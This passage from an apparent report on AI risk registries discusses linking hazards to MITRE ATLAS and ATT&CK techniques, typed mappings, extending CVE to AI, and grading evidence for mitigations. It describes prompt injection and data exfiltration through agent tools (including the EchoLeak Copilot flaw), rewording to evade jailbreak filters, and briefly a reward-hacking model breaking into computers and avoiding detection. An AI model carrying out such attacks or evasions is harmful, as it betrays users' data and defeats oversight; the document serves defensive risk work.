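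Even a rough count of the entries that need a technique is useful when reporting coverage. Suppose a registry linked 200 of the 1,480 entries to techniques. That is 14% of all entries but 69% of the 290 that seem to need one, so reporting only the 14% would make mostly finished work look barely started. In an extreme case, PromptRiskDB's *AI* page shows zero techniques and zero mitigations for a passage that had nothing to link. The passage is about whether humans or AI systems trigger risks, and the MIT researchers had excluded it from their coding.

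### Links for hazards without an attacker

An accident needs a link to its cause. Slattery and colleagues identify four main ways in which a system can fail to do its job:

- it lacks the skill that the task requires
- it meets conditions that its training did not prepare it for
- it cannot handle unusual inputs, such as noisy or invalid data
- its developers made a mistake or left out a safeguard

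Each of these needs a different repair, so "the AI made an error" is as unhelpful as a generic weakness label is for a software flaw. Sometimes the cause is a combination of systems that work well separately. In one experiment that Slattery and colleagues describe, driving models had learned either American or Indian conventions for giving way to emergency vehicles. When the two kinds were combined, they blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although each followed a convention meant to clear it. Linking this hazard to either model alone would leave out its cause.

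When a model itself misbehaves, the cause often lies in its training. In reward hacking, for example, a model learns to score well on its training measure without doing what its developers wanted. Such a model may still use the same methods as a human hacker, such as breaking into another computer or avoiding detection. Linking the hazard to an ATT&CK technique can then help a security team notice the behaviour. But the registry should label the technique as the model's method and record the training problem separately. Otherwise readers may think that blocking the method solves the problem, when the model could find another way to the same end.

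Slow social harms seldom have a single cause or date. If doctors gradually lose the ability to diagnose patients without AI, nobody can say when the harm occurred. A failure path, which lists the steps from a property of the system to the harm, suits this kind of hazard better. *PRA for AI Framework* sets out one way of building such paths, in which an assessor works forwards from a system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and backwards from the areas of life where the harm would appear. Chin's framework, summarised in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), also models paths to six catastrophic risks, including a gradual loss of control over AI.

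A failure path can be persuasive without much evidence. Errors build up with each step, so each step should have its own evidence and its own status of "proposed" or "accepted". In the doctors' example, a survey might show that doctors use AI for most diagnoses, but the next step, that they have become worse at diagnosing without it, would still be a guess. The MIT repository cannot supply these steps because it does not record how risks affect each other.

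### ATLAS's contents and maturity levels

For hazards that do involve an attack on an AI system, ATLAS is the obvious place to look. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 5.1.0, from November 2025, had 16 tactics and 84 techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so that count is already out of date.

Many of the newer ATLAS techniques concern agents, such as poisoning the context an agent works from or getting it to send data out through its own tools. MITRE also studies incidents as they happen. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE researchers analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent. They matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques, drew the steps in order, and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. Links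 from hazards to chokepoints deserve priority, because an effective defence against one chokepoint could stop several different attacks.

ATT&CK describes what real attackers do, whereas ATLAS also includes attacks that have so far succeeded only in research. It therefore gives each technique one of three maturity levels:

- **Feasible:** researchers have shown that it works in an academic or research setting.
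- **Demonstrated:** a red team (people who attack a system to test it) or a similar exercise has shown that it works on a realistic system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These levels describe the technique, not its link to a particular hazard. Attackers have used prompt injection in real incidents, but that doesn't show that it works on a particular hospital's chatbot. A registry that copies the level should therefore also grade its own evidence for the link. The level also depends on what victims make public, so attackers may already be using a technique rated "feasible".

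### Attacks that seem to be missing

Several studies have looked for attacks that ATLAS lacks. When Kiribuchi and colleagues compared their list with ATLAS in mid-2025, they found five without an entry. Besides prompt stealing and adversarial fine-tuning, these were:

- attribute inference, in which an attacker works out an undisclosed fact about a person in the training data
- property inference, which reveals a fact about the training data as a whole
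- Rowhammer, in which repeated access to a computer's memory changes the contents of neighbouring memory

However, ATLAS had a general technique for extracting information through a model's query interface, and Kiribuchi and colleagues matched it to their whole group of attacks on training data. Someone looking for attribute inference would therefore have found a relevant but less specific technique.

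The same question of detail affects a larger study. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, collected 93 threats: 26 from ATLAS's incidents, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from the research literature. They used a language model to extract attack methods and weaknesses from more than 300 articles. They report several threats beyond ATLAS's coverage, including these:

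- stealing models through commercial interfaces
- leaks of data that a model has memorised
- attacks in which the model's own comparisons between options guide the attacker to a prompt that works

But ATLAS already had techniques called "Extract ML Model" and "LLM Data Leakage" in mid-2025, according to tables by Kiribuchi and colleagues. The first two threats look like more specific versions of those techniques, so they are weak evidence of a gap. The third seems more likely to be new, although it could be a form of jailbreaking. A registry that treated all three as missing might create duplicate entries, with the defences listed under only one of them.

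Some apparent gaps in ATLAS are outside its subject. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) compares ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's lists with Cisco's own framework on seven points. ATLAS gets "no" for content safety (harmful or toxic output), but it catalogues attacks, and much harmful output occurs without an attacker. It also gets "no" for systems of several agents and their tools, which looks out of date given the agent techniques that MITRE has added. Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven points, as expected given that Cisco chose them, but the table is still a useful list of topics to check.

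Piao and colleagues compared the types of flaw that AI vendors accept as vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies with 320 public incidents linked to 47 vendors, using MIT's taxonomy to classify the flaws. Vendors and academics mostly dealt with technical vulnerabilities, while most of the incidents concerned content safety. So even perfect links between vendors' reports and ATLAS would leave out most of those incidents.

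MIT's categories are also too broad to link hazards to attack techniques. MIT describes subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities and attacks, as including model extraction, data poisoning, adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) and jailbreaking. These need quite different defences, so a security team that knows a reported flaw belongs in 2.2 knows little more than that it is a security problem.

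### Five kinds of link

Many of these disagreements would disappear if each link had a type. Five types cover most of what an AI registry needs:

| Link | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same as | Both entries cover the same thing | Model extraction in NIST's taxonomy and in ATLAS |
| Broader than | The first entry includes the second and more besides | NIST's "Reconstruction" and model inversion (recovering training data from a model) |
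| Narrower than | The second entry includes the first and more besides | Stealing a model through a commercial interface, and model extraction |
| Enables | The first makes the second possible | A product that obeys text from outsiders, and prompt injection |
| Contributes to | The first makes the second more likely or more serious | Staff who trust a score without checking it, and wrongful refusals of benefits |

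The first three types compare what entries mean, and the other two describe causes. If two entries mean the same thing, a defence listed for one should work for the other. If one entry is broader, its defences may help with the narrower one, but somebody has to check. If one thing enables another, preventing the first may prevent the second, though their defences could have nothing in common.

The tables by Kiribuchi and colleagues show the problems that untyped links can cause. They match three attacks (attribute inference, model inversion and data reconstruction) to one NIST entry, "Reconstruction". A program that read every match as "same as" would conclude that the three attacks were identical. The tables also match prompt injection to six NIST entries, including "Compromising Connected Resources", which an attacker achieves through injection. They match Rowhammer, a way of tampering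 with memory, to model extraction, the theft of a model, so that link could mean "enables" at most. People reading the tables can work out these differences, but software using them can misread the links.

A generic "related" link has the same problem on a larger scale. MIT's subdomain 2.2 contains about 100 risks. If a registry marks the subdomain as related to ATLAS's 84 techniques, it implies about 8,400 risk-technique pairs, none of which anyone has considered. This would raise coverage to 100% without giving readers any more useful information.

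A new tool from MIT's researchers brings their datasets together but leaves readers to draw the connections. A user chooses a subdomain and gets its risks, incidents and governance documents on one page. Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026), in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, call this "co-location rather than synthesis". They also warn that each incident has only one subdomain, even though many involve several. Somebody looking at privacy would miss an incident classified under fraud, even if it began with stolen data.

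### Mappings that software can read

*Risk Atlas Nexus*, by Vejsbjerg, Nair and colleagues, describes an open-source IBM system that joins several risk frameworks through a shared set of definitions. The system stores typed links between the frameworks in a form that programs can use. When a company describes how it plans to use AI, the system suggests likely risks and mitigations.

IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* lists 556 risks and prints the full entry for one, the evasion attack, in which small changes to the input make a model give wrong results. The entry has separate fields for exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches. The exact and close fields are empty, and the broad field contains NIST's "information security" category, so a reader can tell that NIST's category includes evasion attacks but is not specifically about them.

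The "related" field is less carefully designed. It contains a risk from another company's list, MIT's subdomain 2.2, and MIT's codes for "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment". The first two are topics a reader might want to look up next. The codes are facts about the risk and would be better in their own fields. A program that follows "related" links could connect an evasion attack to every other intentional risk, including political propaganda and building weapons.

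A registry can record these links in an existing format, the Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM), which is essentially a table with one link per row. Each row contains the two entries, the type of link and the justification for it, such as a person's judgement or a program's comparison of words. Optional columns give the author, the date, the confidence and the version of each catalogue. SSSOM can also record that two entries do not match, so it can include the rejected links described earlier. SSSOM files usually take their link types from the vocabulary IBM uses (exact, close, broad, narrow and related matches), so a registry would have to add "enables" and "contributes to" itself.

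Three details can still cause mistakes, whatever the format:

- **Direction.** In this vocabulary, a "broad match" points from an entry to a broader one. It is easy to read it the other way round, as a statement that the first entry is the broad one.
- **Words with two meanings.** MIT's "intent" is whether a harm was deliberate. In IBM's system, an "intent" is the use to which a company plans to put AI.
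- **Numbers that move.** In the 2026 paper by Slattery and colleagues, subdomain 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 covers fraud. On the repository's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the two numbers are the other way round. A program that matched them by number alone would file fraud under weapons.

Storing each entry's name beside its number would catch the last mistake, and would have caught the mistyped number that linked Git LFS to a WordPress plugin.

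### Two hazards, linked step by step

The Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-32711, needs an attacker, since Microsoft describes it as letting an unauthorised attacker disclose information. Model drift can happen without one. Suppose a benefits agency buys a model that scores applications accurately. The economy then changes, applicants no longer resemble those in the training data, and the scores become less reliable.

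Microsoft's description of the Copilot flaw, also known as EchoLeak, includes the phrase "Ai command injection". That phrase fits ATLAS's technique "LLM Prompt Injection", so a reviewer could accept a link between the flaw and the technique. The link's type is "enables", because the flaw makes the injection possible. Leung and colleagues classify the flaw as indirect prompt injection that works without a click from the victim. That supports a more specific link, but the reviewer should cite their paper as the evidence because Microsoft's description doesn't say the injection is indirect.

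Three other ATLAS techniques seem plausible at first. "LLM Data Leakage" describes what the attacker gains, so it belongs in the record as the primary impact. "RAG Poisoning" means planting material where an AI system will retrieve it. That may well have happened here, but the official record has no details of how the instructions reached Copilot, so the link should stay "proposed". "LLM Jailbreak" can be rejected because nothing in the record suggests the attacker had to overcome the model's safety rules.

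The reviewer can also link the flaw to the conditions behind it. Leung and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. An assistant that has all three can leak data if an attacker gets it to follow malicious instructions. The link should be "contributes to", because an assistant could have all three and still resist a particular attack.

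For the benefits model, a search of ATLAS would turn up "Erode ML Model Integrity", in which an attacker gradually makes a model less reliable. The symptom is the same, so a language model suggesting links might rank this technique highly. The reviewer should still reject the link, because the cause here is a change in the applicants, and defences against tampering would not make the scores more accurate. If the agency also fears sabotage, it should record that as a separate hazard with its own links.

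The drift needs a failure path instead:

1. The economy changes, and different people apply for benefits.
2. The model's scores become less accurate for them.
3. Nobody notices, because the agency does not compare scores with outcomes.
4. Staff rely on the scores and refuse people who are entitled to help.

Steps 1 and 2 are causes, and steps 3 and 4 contribute to the harm. The agency could intervene at several points. For example, it could check a sample of refusals every month, an idea that no search for attack techniques would have produced.

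| Field | Copilot flaw | Benefits model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Required | None |
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection (accepted) | Not applicable |
| Primary impact | LLM Data Leakage (accepted) | Not applicable |
| Other candidates | RAG Poisoning (proposed); LLM Jailbreak (rejected) | Erode ML Model Integrity (rejected) |
| Cause or failure path | Untrusted text, private data and outside communication together | Changed applicants, no monitoring, reliance on scores |
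| MIT subdomain | 2.1, privacy, and 2.2, security | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness |

The technique names are those ATLAS used in mid-2025. A real record would also include the reviewer, the date, the ATLAS version and the evidence for each decision.

### Should CVE be extended to AI?

The Copilot flaw has a CVE number, unlike the benefits model. People disagree about which cases between these two the vulnerability model should cover.

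The argument for extending the CVE system to AI starts from the view that a data leak is a vulnerability whatever kind of software failed. Piao and colleagues explain that vendors who take this view may see no need for special rules, as long as reporters can describe an AI flaw as a breach of an ordinary security goal, such as an outsider running code on the vendor's systems. Extending CVE is also practical, because security teams already track CVE numbers, vendors already issue them, and a second system would leave people checking two lists. ATLAS is a good precedent because MITRE built it on ATT&CK's structure.

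The opposing argument is that a CVE record depends on a fixed product, a version number and a patch, which AI often lacks. A model follows rules learned from data rather than instructions that people wrote, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. Piao and colleagues treat it as an open question whether vendors can patch a model at all. They give the example of Boucher and colleagues, who told several companies that a single invisible change to a text's encoding could disrupt their language models. Most of the model providers did not fix the problem at the time. Developers also retrain and update models continually, as Slattery and colleagues point out, so a version number may not identify the exact model that someone used.

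The Copilot record shows that a vulnerability record can be useful without a version number. Customers have nothing to install, but a shared identifier lets everybody refer to the same flaw. Deciding what counts as one flaw is harder. The CVE rules count problems separately if developers could fix them independently. Suppose a jailbreak works on models from five companies. Each company trains its model to refuse that prompt, but a reworded version still works on three of them. The rules do not settle whether this is one flaw, five or eight.

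A fix is also hard to confirm when an attack works only some of the time. If a prompt succeeds in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries it 50 times after an update has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing no successes even if nothing has changed, and could wrongly declare the flaw fixed. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 150 attempts. For a flaw in a model's behaviour, a registry should record the success rate, the number of attempts and the date instead of just "affected" or "fixed".

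Thousands of products can also use the same model. Leung and colleagues, who study which AI losses insurers will cover, regard this as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one fault in a model could harm many customers at once. In a CVE record, the vendor lists the affected products. The developer of a widely used model may not know every product that uses it, and the same fault could be serious in one product and harmless in another because their safeguards differ. A registry would need one record for the model's behaviour, with separate links to the products where the problem has been confirmed.

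The case for extending CVE is strongest for flaws in the software around a model, which controls what an assistant can read, where it can send data and which actions it can take without approval. Developers can change these controls, and other people can check whether the change worked. The case is weaker for jailbreaks and other behaviour learned in training. A CVE number could still give these a common name, but the fields for versions and fixes would be misleading. There is nothing to exploit in the benefits model, so it falls outside the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability. Extending the definition to such cases would mean recording an attack surface, a severity score and a fixed version that do not exist.

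## Linking attack techniques to mitigations

A security team that sees that the Copilot flaw is linked to prompt injection will want to know how to stop prompt injection. To help with this, ATLAS and similar registries link each technique to mitigations. These links are easy to record but hard to interpret, because a mitigation could be anything from an untested idea to a defence that has stopped real attacks.

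### What a mitigation link means

A mitigation link means at least that somebody thought the measure was relevant to the technique. It does not establish whether the measure works, how well, or against which variants of the attack. For example, MITRE links the PATH technique in the Git LFS chain to auditing. An audit can find an insecure path setting, but somebody still has to change it.

Measures also act at different points. ATLAS counts a measure as a mitigation if it can prevent or detect a technique. MITRE links model validation to data leakage because an evaluation before release can reveal that a model gives away sensitive information. The evaluation doesn't stop the leak. Other measures only limit the damage. An assistant that cannot send anything to outside addresses may still obey instructions hidden in an email, but it can't pass the user's files to the attacker that way.

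Copies of a catalogue can make its links look stronger than they are. In a 2024 copy of ATLAS hosted by CIRCL, one entry recommends training models on hostile inputs to make them more robust. Its "mitigates" link to another entry has a likelihood tag of "almost-certain". The tag probably expresses confidence that the two entries are related, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the defence is almost certain to work.

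### A few dozen mitigations for hundreds of techniques

ATT&CK has separate parts for company networks (Enterprise), mobile phones and industrial control systems. The table uses MITRE's October 2026 counts for these parts, MITRE's September 2025 count for ATLAS, and a later ATLAS count from the training organisation EC-Council.

| Catalogue | Mitigations | Techniques and sub-techniques | Techniques per mitigation |
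|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK, Enterprise | 44 | 706 | 16.0 |
| ATT&CK, mobile | 13 | 125 | 9.6 |
| ATT&CK, industrial | 53 | 104 | 2.0 |
| ATLAS, September 2025 | 26 | 112 | 4.3 |
| ATLAS, later count | 35 | 170 | 4.9 |

EC-Council gives a single figure of 170 techniques, which probably includes sub-techniques. If so, ATLAS gained 58 techniques and nine mitigations between the two counts, or more than six techniques for each mitigation. Cisco's framework was even more uneven at first, because in December 2025 Chang and colleagues listed 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques but planned to publish mitigations later.

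One mitigation can apply to many techniques, so these ratios do not mean that most attacks lack a defence. The ratios also depend heavily on how broadly MITRE words each entry. For example, MITRE ATT&CK's *Enterprise Mitigations* includes "Application Developer Guidance", which covers any guidance or training that helps developers avoid introducing weaknesses, whether it lasts an hour or a year. Splitting another entry, "Audit", into ten would raise the Enterprise ratio without adding any defences. The industrial part of ATT&CK has more mitigations than the Enterprise part and about a seventh as many techniques, but this does not mean that industrial systems are safer.

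ATT&CK's entries for detection are much more specific than those for mitigation. The Enterprise part has 703 detection strategies, almost one for each of its 706 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE evidently expects people to detect each attack differently but to prevent many attacks with the same few measures.

The number of techniques with no mitigation and the share of links that belong to the most common mitigations would both be more useful than the ratio. Suppose a registry has 170 techniques and 340 mitigation links. The average is two links per technique, but if five very general mitigations account for 250 of the links, many techniques may have no specific defence. Any registry can calculate both figures from its own data in a few minutes.

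### What three detection products covered

The best evidence on what coverage means in practice comes from conventional security. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examines three commercial products that look for signs of attack on an organisation's computers. The products use rules that search records of what a computer has done. Vendors tag most rules with an ATT&CK technique, and each tag in effect links that technique to a defence.

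A product can count as covering a technique even if it has a rule for only one form of it. For example, Carbon Black has a rule that looks for log clearing with the Windows program `wevtutil.exe`. The rule is tagged T1070, "Indicator Removal", which also includes other ways of removing traces.

The researchers took a snapshot of the rules in October 2022, when ATT&CK's Enterprise part had 191 techniques. They left out sub-techniques because vendors rarely tagged them.

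| Product | Tagged rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by rules rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | No risk ratings |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% |

The last column counts only rules the vendor rated as high-risk. Analysts are likely to look at these alerts first, so the products' practical coverage may be closer to a quarter of ATT&CK than to half. The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for the misuse of trusted system programs, while about a tenth of ATT&CK's techniques had only one rule in any given product. Sigma, a collection of rules written by the security community, covered 79% of techniques, but its rules may not all go through the same quality checks.

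Together, the three commercial products covered 138 techniques, or 72%. If each product's coverage were independent of the others', they would be expected to cover about 89% (1 − 0.45 × 0.48 × 0.52). The products tend to cover the same techniques, so buying a second one fills fewer gaps than you would expect from the individual percentages.

None of the three covered the remaining 53 techniques. Three researchers read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and agreed on likely reasons for the gaps, sometimes more than one per technique.

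| Likely reason for having no rule | Techniques |
|---|---|
| The suggested way of detecting it works poorly | 21 |
| It targets systems other than the computers being watched | 13 |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 |
| The suggested way of detecting it is too vague | 9 |
| It happens on somebody else's platform, such as social media | 8 |
| It requires tracing a chain of events | 4 |
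| Other reasons (hardware, removable media, human behaviour) | 7 |
| Unknown | 2 |

For 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row, MITRE warns on the technique's page that the suggested detection is ineffective. A vendor could add a rule anyway and raise its coverage, but customers would get more false alarms. Virkud and colleagues conclude that full coverage is neither possible nor desirable for this kind of product. The researchers inferred the vendors' reasons for not adding rules from MITRE's text, and the vendors may have had others.

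The study compared tags without running any attacks, so even the 25% is an upper limit on what the rules would catch. Rules can also fail after installation. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* reports that, on average, 13% of the detection rules in the systems companies use to collect logs and raise alerts could never trigger, because of problems such as missing log fields. The figures come from CardinalOps, a security vendor with a commercial interest in finding such faults, but the faults are easy to confirm.

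### When products label the same attack differently

Coverage also depends on which technique the vendor chooses for each rule. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malware or hacking groups, that were named in the rules of at least two of the products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared any technique. The products agreed completely on only one threat. They agreed on 37 of the 296 technique labels for these threats, or 12.5%.

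Some of this disagreement is harmless. A hacking group does many things, and one vendor may have written a rule for its phishing emails while another looked for its malware. But the researchers also found different labels on rules that detect the same behaviour:

| Behaviour | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Running `nslookup.exe`, a tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options | Elastic: "Application Layer Protocol", for controlling a machine remotely | Splunk: "Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol", for stealing data |
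| Impersonating a user through a named pipe, a channel between programs | Elastic and Carbon Black: "Access Token Manipulation" | Splunk: "Command and Scripting Interpreter" and "Create or Modify System Process" |
| Exploiting CVE-2021-4034 to gain higher privileges on Linux | Carbon Black: "Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism" | Splunk and Elastic: "Exploitation for Privilege Escalation" |

The two `nslookup.exe` rules are nearly identical, but an analyst using Elastic would suspect that somebody was controlling the machine, and one using Splunk would suspect data theft. A company that used both products would count two techniques as covered, although both rules detect the same thing. The combined coverage figure of 72% may therefore be too high.

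MITRE staff told the researchers that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be a good thing. This is reasonable for an analyst reading a single alert, since both labels are defensible and each suggests something to check, but much less reasonable when people add up the labels. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that its customers read 90% coverage as "90% secure". MITRE advises against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and warns that detecting one way of carrying out a technique is not enough.

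### Measuring the depth of detection

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, has proposed a more detailed measure. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, divides each technique into implementations, meaning distinct ways of carrying it out. An attacker can create a scheduled task on Windows through PowerShell, by editing the Registry, or with the command `schtasks.exe`, for example. These leave different traces, so a rule for one may miss the others. Implementation coverage is the share of known implementations that a set of rules can detect:

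implementation coverage = implementations detected / implementations known

If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules detect two, implementation coverage is 2/8. On the usual ATT&CK chart, the technique would be green, meaning "covered", whether the rules detected two implementations or all eight.

The measure also includes the quality of each detection. Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid triggering the detection. An earlier version of the project, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting The Pyramid v2.0.0*, has five levels of robustness. The lowest is for values that change easily, such as a file's hash (a fingerprint calculated from its contents). The Center notes that an attacker can get a new hash by recompiling the program. The highest is for traces that an attacker cannot avoid leaving when using the technique.

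Precision is how well a detection separates attacks from normal activity, and it matters most when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector for prompt injection catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a million messages will contain 100 attacks. The detector will catch 95 of them and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in a hundred will be real. If a registry records only the 95%, readers can't tell how many alerts will be false, and so whether the detector is usable.

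Researchers at the Center for Threat-Informed Defense built the list of implementations by using a language model to break down ATT&CK's examples and a public collection of attack tests. A program then reads detection rules, works out which implementations they could detect, and looks up standard scores for robustness and precision. The center's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, in which high coverage of techniques hid gaps in the coverage of implementations and weaknesses in the rules.

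This clearly improves on counting tags, but it has limits. The program analyses the rule's logic without running the attack, so a rule that can never trigger because the log it needs is missing could still score well. Nobody knows how many implementations are missing from the list, and 2/8 becomes 2/9 when somebody invents another. The fraction also weights all implementations equally, though attackers may use one most of the time. Weighting by reported use would help, but defenders mostly report the attacks they can detect.

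The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has also studied which logs are worth collecting. It scores each log source on how detailed the data are, how much volume they generate and how quickly they arrive, and on three factors that depend on the technique: robustness, coverage of implementations, and context about intent. It keeps cost separate because cost varies between teams. Context is especially important for AI agents. An agent that sends a file to an outside address may be following the user's request or an attacker's hidden instruction, and a log of network traffic alone would look the same in both cases. A link to a detection measure should therefore state which records the measure needs, such as the full prompt and the agent's tool calls.

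The idea of implementations applies well to AI. Prompt injection could arrive in a chat message, a web page, an email, an image or the output of another tool, and an attacker could spread it over several messages or write it in another language. If a company has tested its filter only on English chat messages, a link from the filter to "LLM Prompt Injection" covers only one of at least seven variants. The idea of robustness also applies. A filter that blocks known jailbreak phrases is easy to evade, like a rule that looks for a file's hash, because the attacker only has to reword the request. Removing the assistant's access to outside addresses is harder to get around, since an attacker stealing data needs some way to receive it.

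### The mitigations that AI frameworks propose

ATLAS has only a few dozen mitigations, but people have proposed many more. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) collects 831 from 13 widely discussed documents published between 2023 and 2025, including government guidance, standards, academic reports and proposed laws. It defines a mitigation as an action that reduces the likelihood or impact of a risk, but the researchers did not test whether the proposed actions do this.

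They tried to automate the extraction with language models, which sometimes invented, merged or left out mitigations, so people did the final work. To build the taxonomy, they grouped the mitigations from four documents and experimented with several structures, one of which sorted them by the risk they address. The structure that fitted most mitigations combined the stages of an AI system's life with a distinction between technical and human measures. After three rounds of revision, they had four categories with 23 subcategories, which accommodated 815 of the 831 mitigations:

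- **Governance and oversight**, such as board responsibility and protection for whistleblowers
- **Technical and security**, such as protecting a model from theft and filtering its output
- **Operational process**, such as testing, staged release and incident response
- **Transparency and accountability**, such as documentation and access for outside researchers

Governance and oversight accounts for 248 mitigations, or 30%. Many of these have no sensible link to a particular attack technique. Protecting whistleblowers may well make a company's AI safer, but linking it to prompt injection would not help someone defend a chatbot. A registry should instead link such measures to hazards or to steps in a failure path.

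Saeri and colleagues also recorded whether each document connects its mitigations to risks. Adding up their figures gives the following:

| Connection to risks | Documents | Mitigations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 7 | 539 | 65% |
| Implied by the wording | 2 | 221 | 27% |
| None | 4 | 71 | 9% |

Even an explicit link can be too vague to test. One framework links "implement AI alignment validation system" to the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. A company could not tell from that link what to build or how to check whether it worked.

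Another obstacle is that frameworks use the same name for different actions. Saeri and colleagues found that "red teaming" and "risk management" each refer to different people, activities and ways of reducing risk. Red teaming could mean that staff at one company spend an afternoon trying to make a chatbot swear, or that outside specialists at another spend a month attacking an agent with access to real tools. If a registry lists both as "red teaming", the evidence for the second will seem to support the first. Neither exercise reduces risk until somebody fixes the problems it finds, so the registry should also record whether the measure includes those fixes.

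The project has since grown, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* now has more than 2,200 mitigations from 47 frameworks. It classifies each one by its aim and how it brings about change, and also by who acts, at what stage, against which risk, and for which part of risk management. Recording who acts would separate the two kinds of red teaming above. The site also proposes PRIMER, a shared standard for reporting mitigations.

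### An evidence scale for mitigation links

An AI registry could grade the evidence for its mitigation links, much as ATLAS grades the maturity of its techniques, with four levels:

| Level | What the registry needs before using it |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A source recommends the measure for this technique |
| Tested by its authors | The people who developed or sell the measure have published results against this technique |
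| Tested independently against attackers who adapt | Other people, who knew how the measure worked, changed their attacks to get around it |
| Observed in use | Records from a working system show what happened when the measure met real attacks |

The third level matters because published AI defences have often failed when testers adapted their attacks to them. A developer normally tests a defence on existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence first. For example, OWASP's *Threats through use* notes that people have crafted hostile inputs to get past detectors of unusual input. OWASP still considers such detectors critical, and a defence that a skilled attacker can beat may still be worth having against less skilled attackers.

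The levels describe kinds of evidence, and a higher level isn't always better evidence. A filter may have run for a year without a known breach because no capable attacker tried it, or because nobody noticed a breach. If a measure has both an independent test and a record of use, the registry should record both.

The test result needs its own field, because "tested independently" is equally true of a defence that stopped every attack and one that stopped none. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker can usually try again. If a filter blocks 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A defence against a persistent attacker can therefore need a much higher success rate than a defence against one careless user.

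Evidence also becomes outdated as models and attacks change. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, using the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, to support continuously monitoring and updating AI systems' security. If no fixed set of defences stays reliable permanently, test results are of little use without a date.

### Two registries with the same coverage

Suppose two registries each list the same 40 techniques and have one mitigation for 32 of them. Both have 80% coverage. The evidence behind their links is very different:

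| Strongest evidence for the link | Registry A | Registry B |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 27 | 8 |
| Tested by its authors | 4 | 13 |
| Tested independently against attackers who adapt | 1 | 8 |
| Observed in use | 0 | 3 |
| No mitigation | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 40 | 40 |

In registry A, five techniques (12.5%) have a mitigation that anyone has tested or seen in use, compared with 24 (60%) in registry B. A company choosing defences from registry A would mostly rely on recommendations.

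Suppose three of the eight independent tests in B found that the defence failed. If B's staff delete those three links, coverage drops to 29 of 40, or 72.5%. B then looks worse than A, even though A's untested defences might fail just as often. If registries competed on coverage, their staff would have a reason to avoid testing.

B's staff should keep the three links and mark them "failed in testing", which also saves other people from trying the same defence. The "rejected" status is for links between unrelated entries, whereas a failed defence was relevant to the technique but did not work. B can then report that 80% of techniques have a proposed or tested mitigation, and that 21 of the 40 have one that is supported by some evidence and has not failed an independent test. The second figure is far more useful to somebody deciding what to install.

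### What to record with each link

The link record described earlier already has fields for the origin, the reviewer and the date. A mitigation link needs several more. This example is invented:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection, with the ATLAS version |
| Measure | A filter checks web pages and emails before the assistant reads them |
| Who acts | The company that runs the assistant |
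| Effect | Prevents the attack by removing the instructions |
| Variants tested | Hidden instructions in English text |
| Variants not tested | Images, other languages, attacks spread over several messages |
| Evidence level | Tested independently against attackers who adapt |
| Result | Blocked 196 of 200 standard attacks and 120 of 200 adapted ones |
| Side effects | Removed text from 1% of harmless pages |
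| System and test date | Model version, filter version and day of the test |
| Source | The testers' report |

In this record, the filter's success rate fell from 98% to 60% once the testers adapted their attacks. A 60% success rate may be good enough for an assistant that only summarises news. If the assistant can send email, the company should probably add a second defence, such as asking the user to approve each message.

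The technique field should be as specific as the evidence allows. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI agents and their mitigations, which is open for comment until 18 December. It includes a separate index meant to make precise references easier. Linking a test to one entry in such an index would be safer than linking it to prompt injection in general.

A registry can fill in all these fields in stages. For a catalogue the size of ATLAS at the later count, one person could sort through every pair of technique and mitigation in about 50 hours, at the same rate of half a minute per pair, and mark the plausible ones "proposed". Staff could then look for test results on the techniques that attackers have already used in real incidents. Each result might take an hour or more to read and record properly, so a small team may only get through a few dozen a month.

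## What readers conclude from an empty or sparse link

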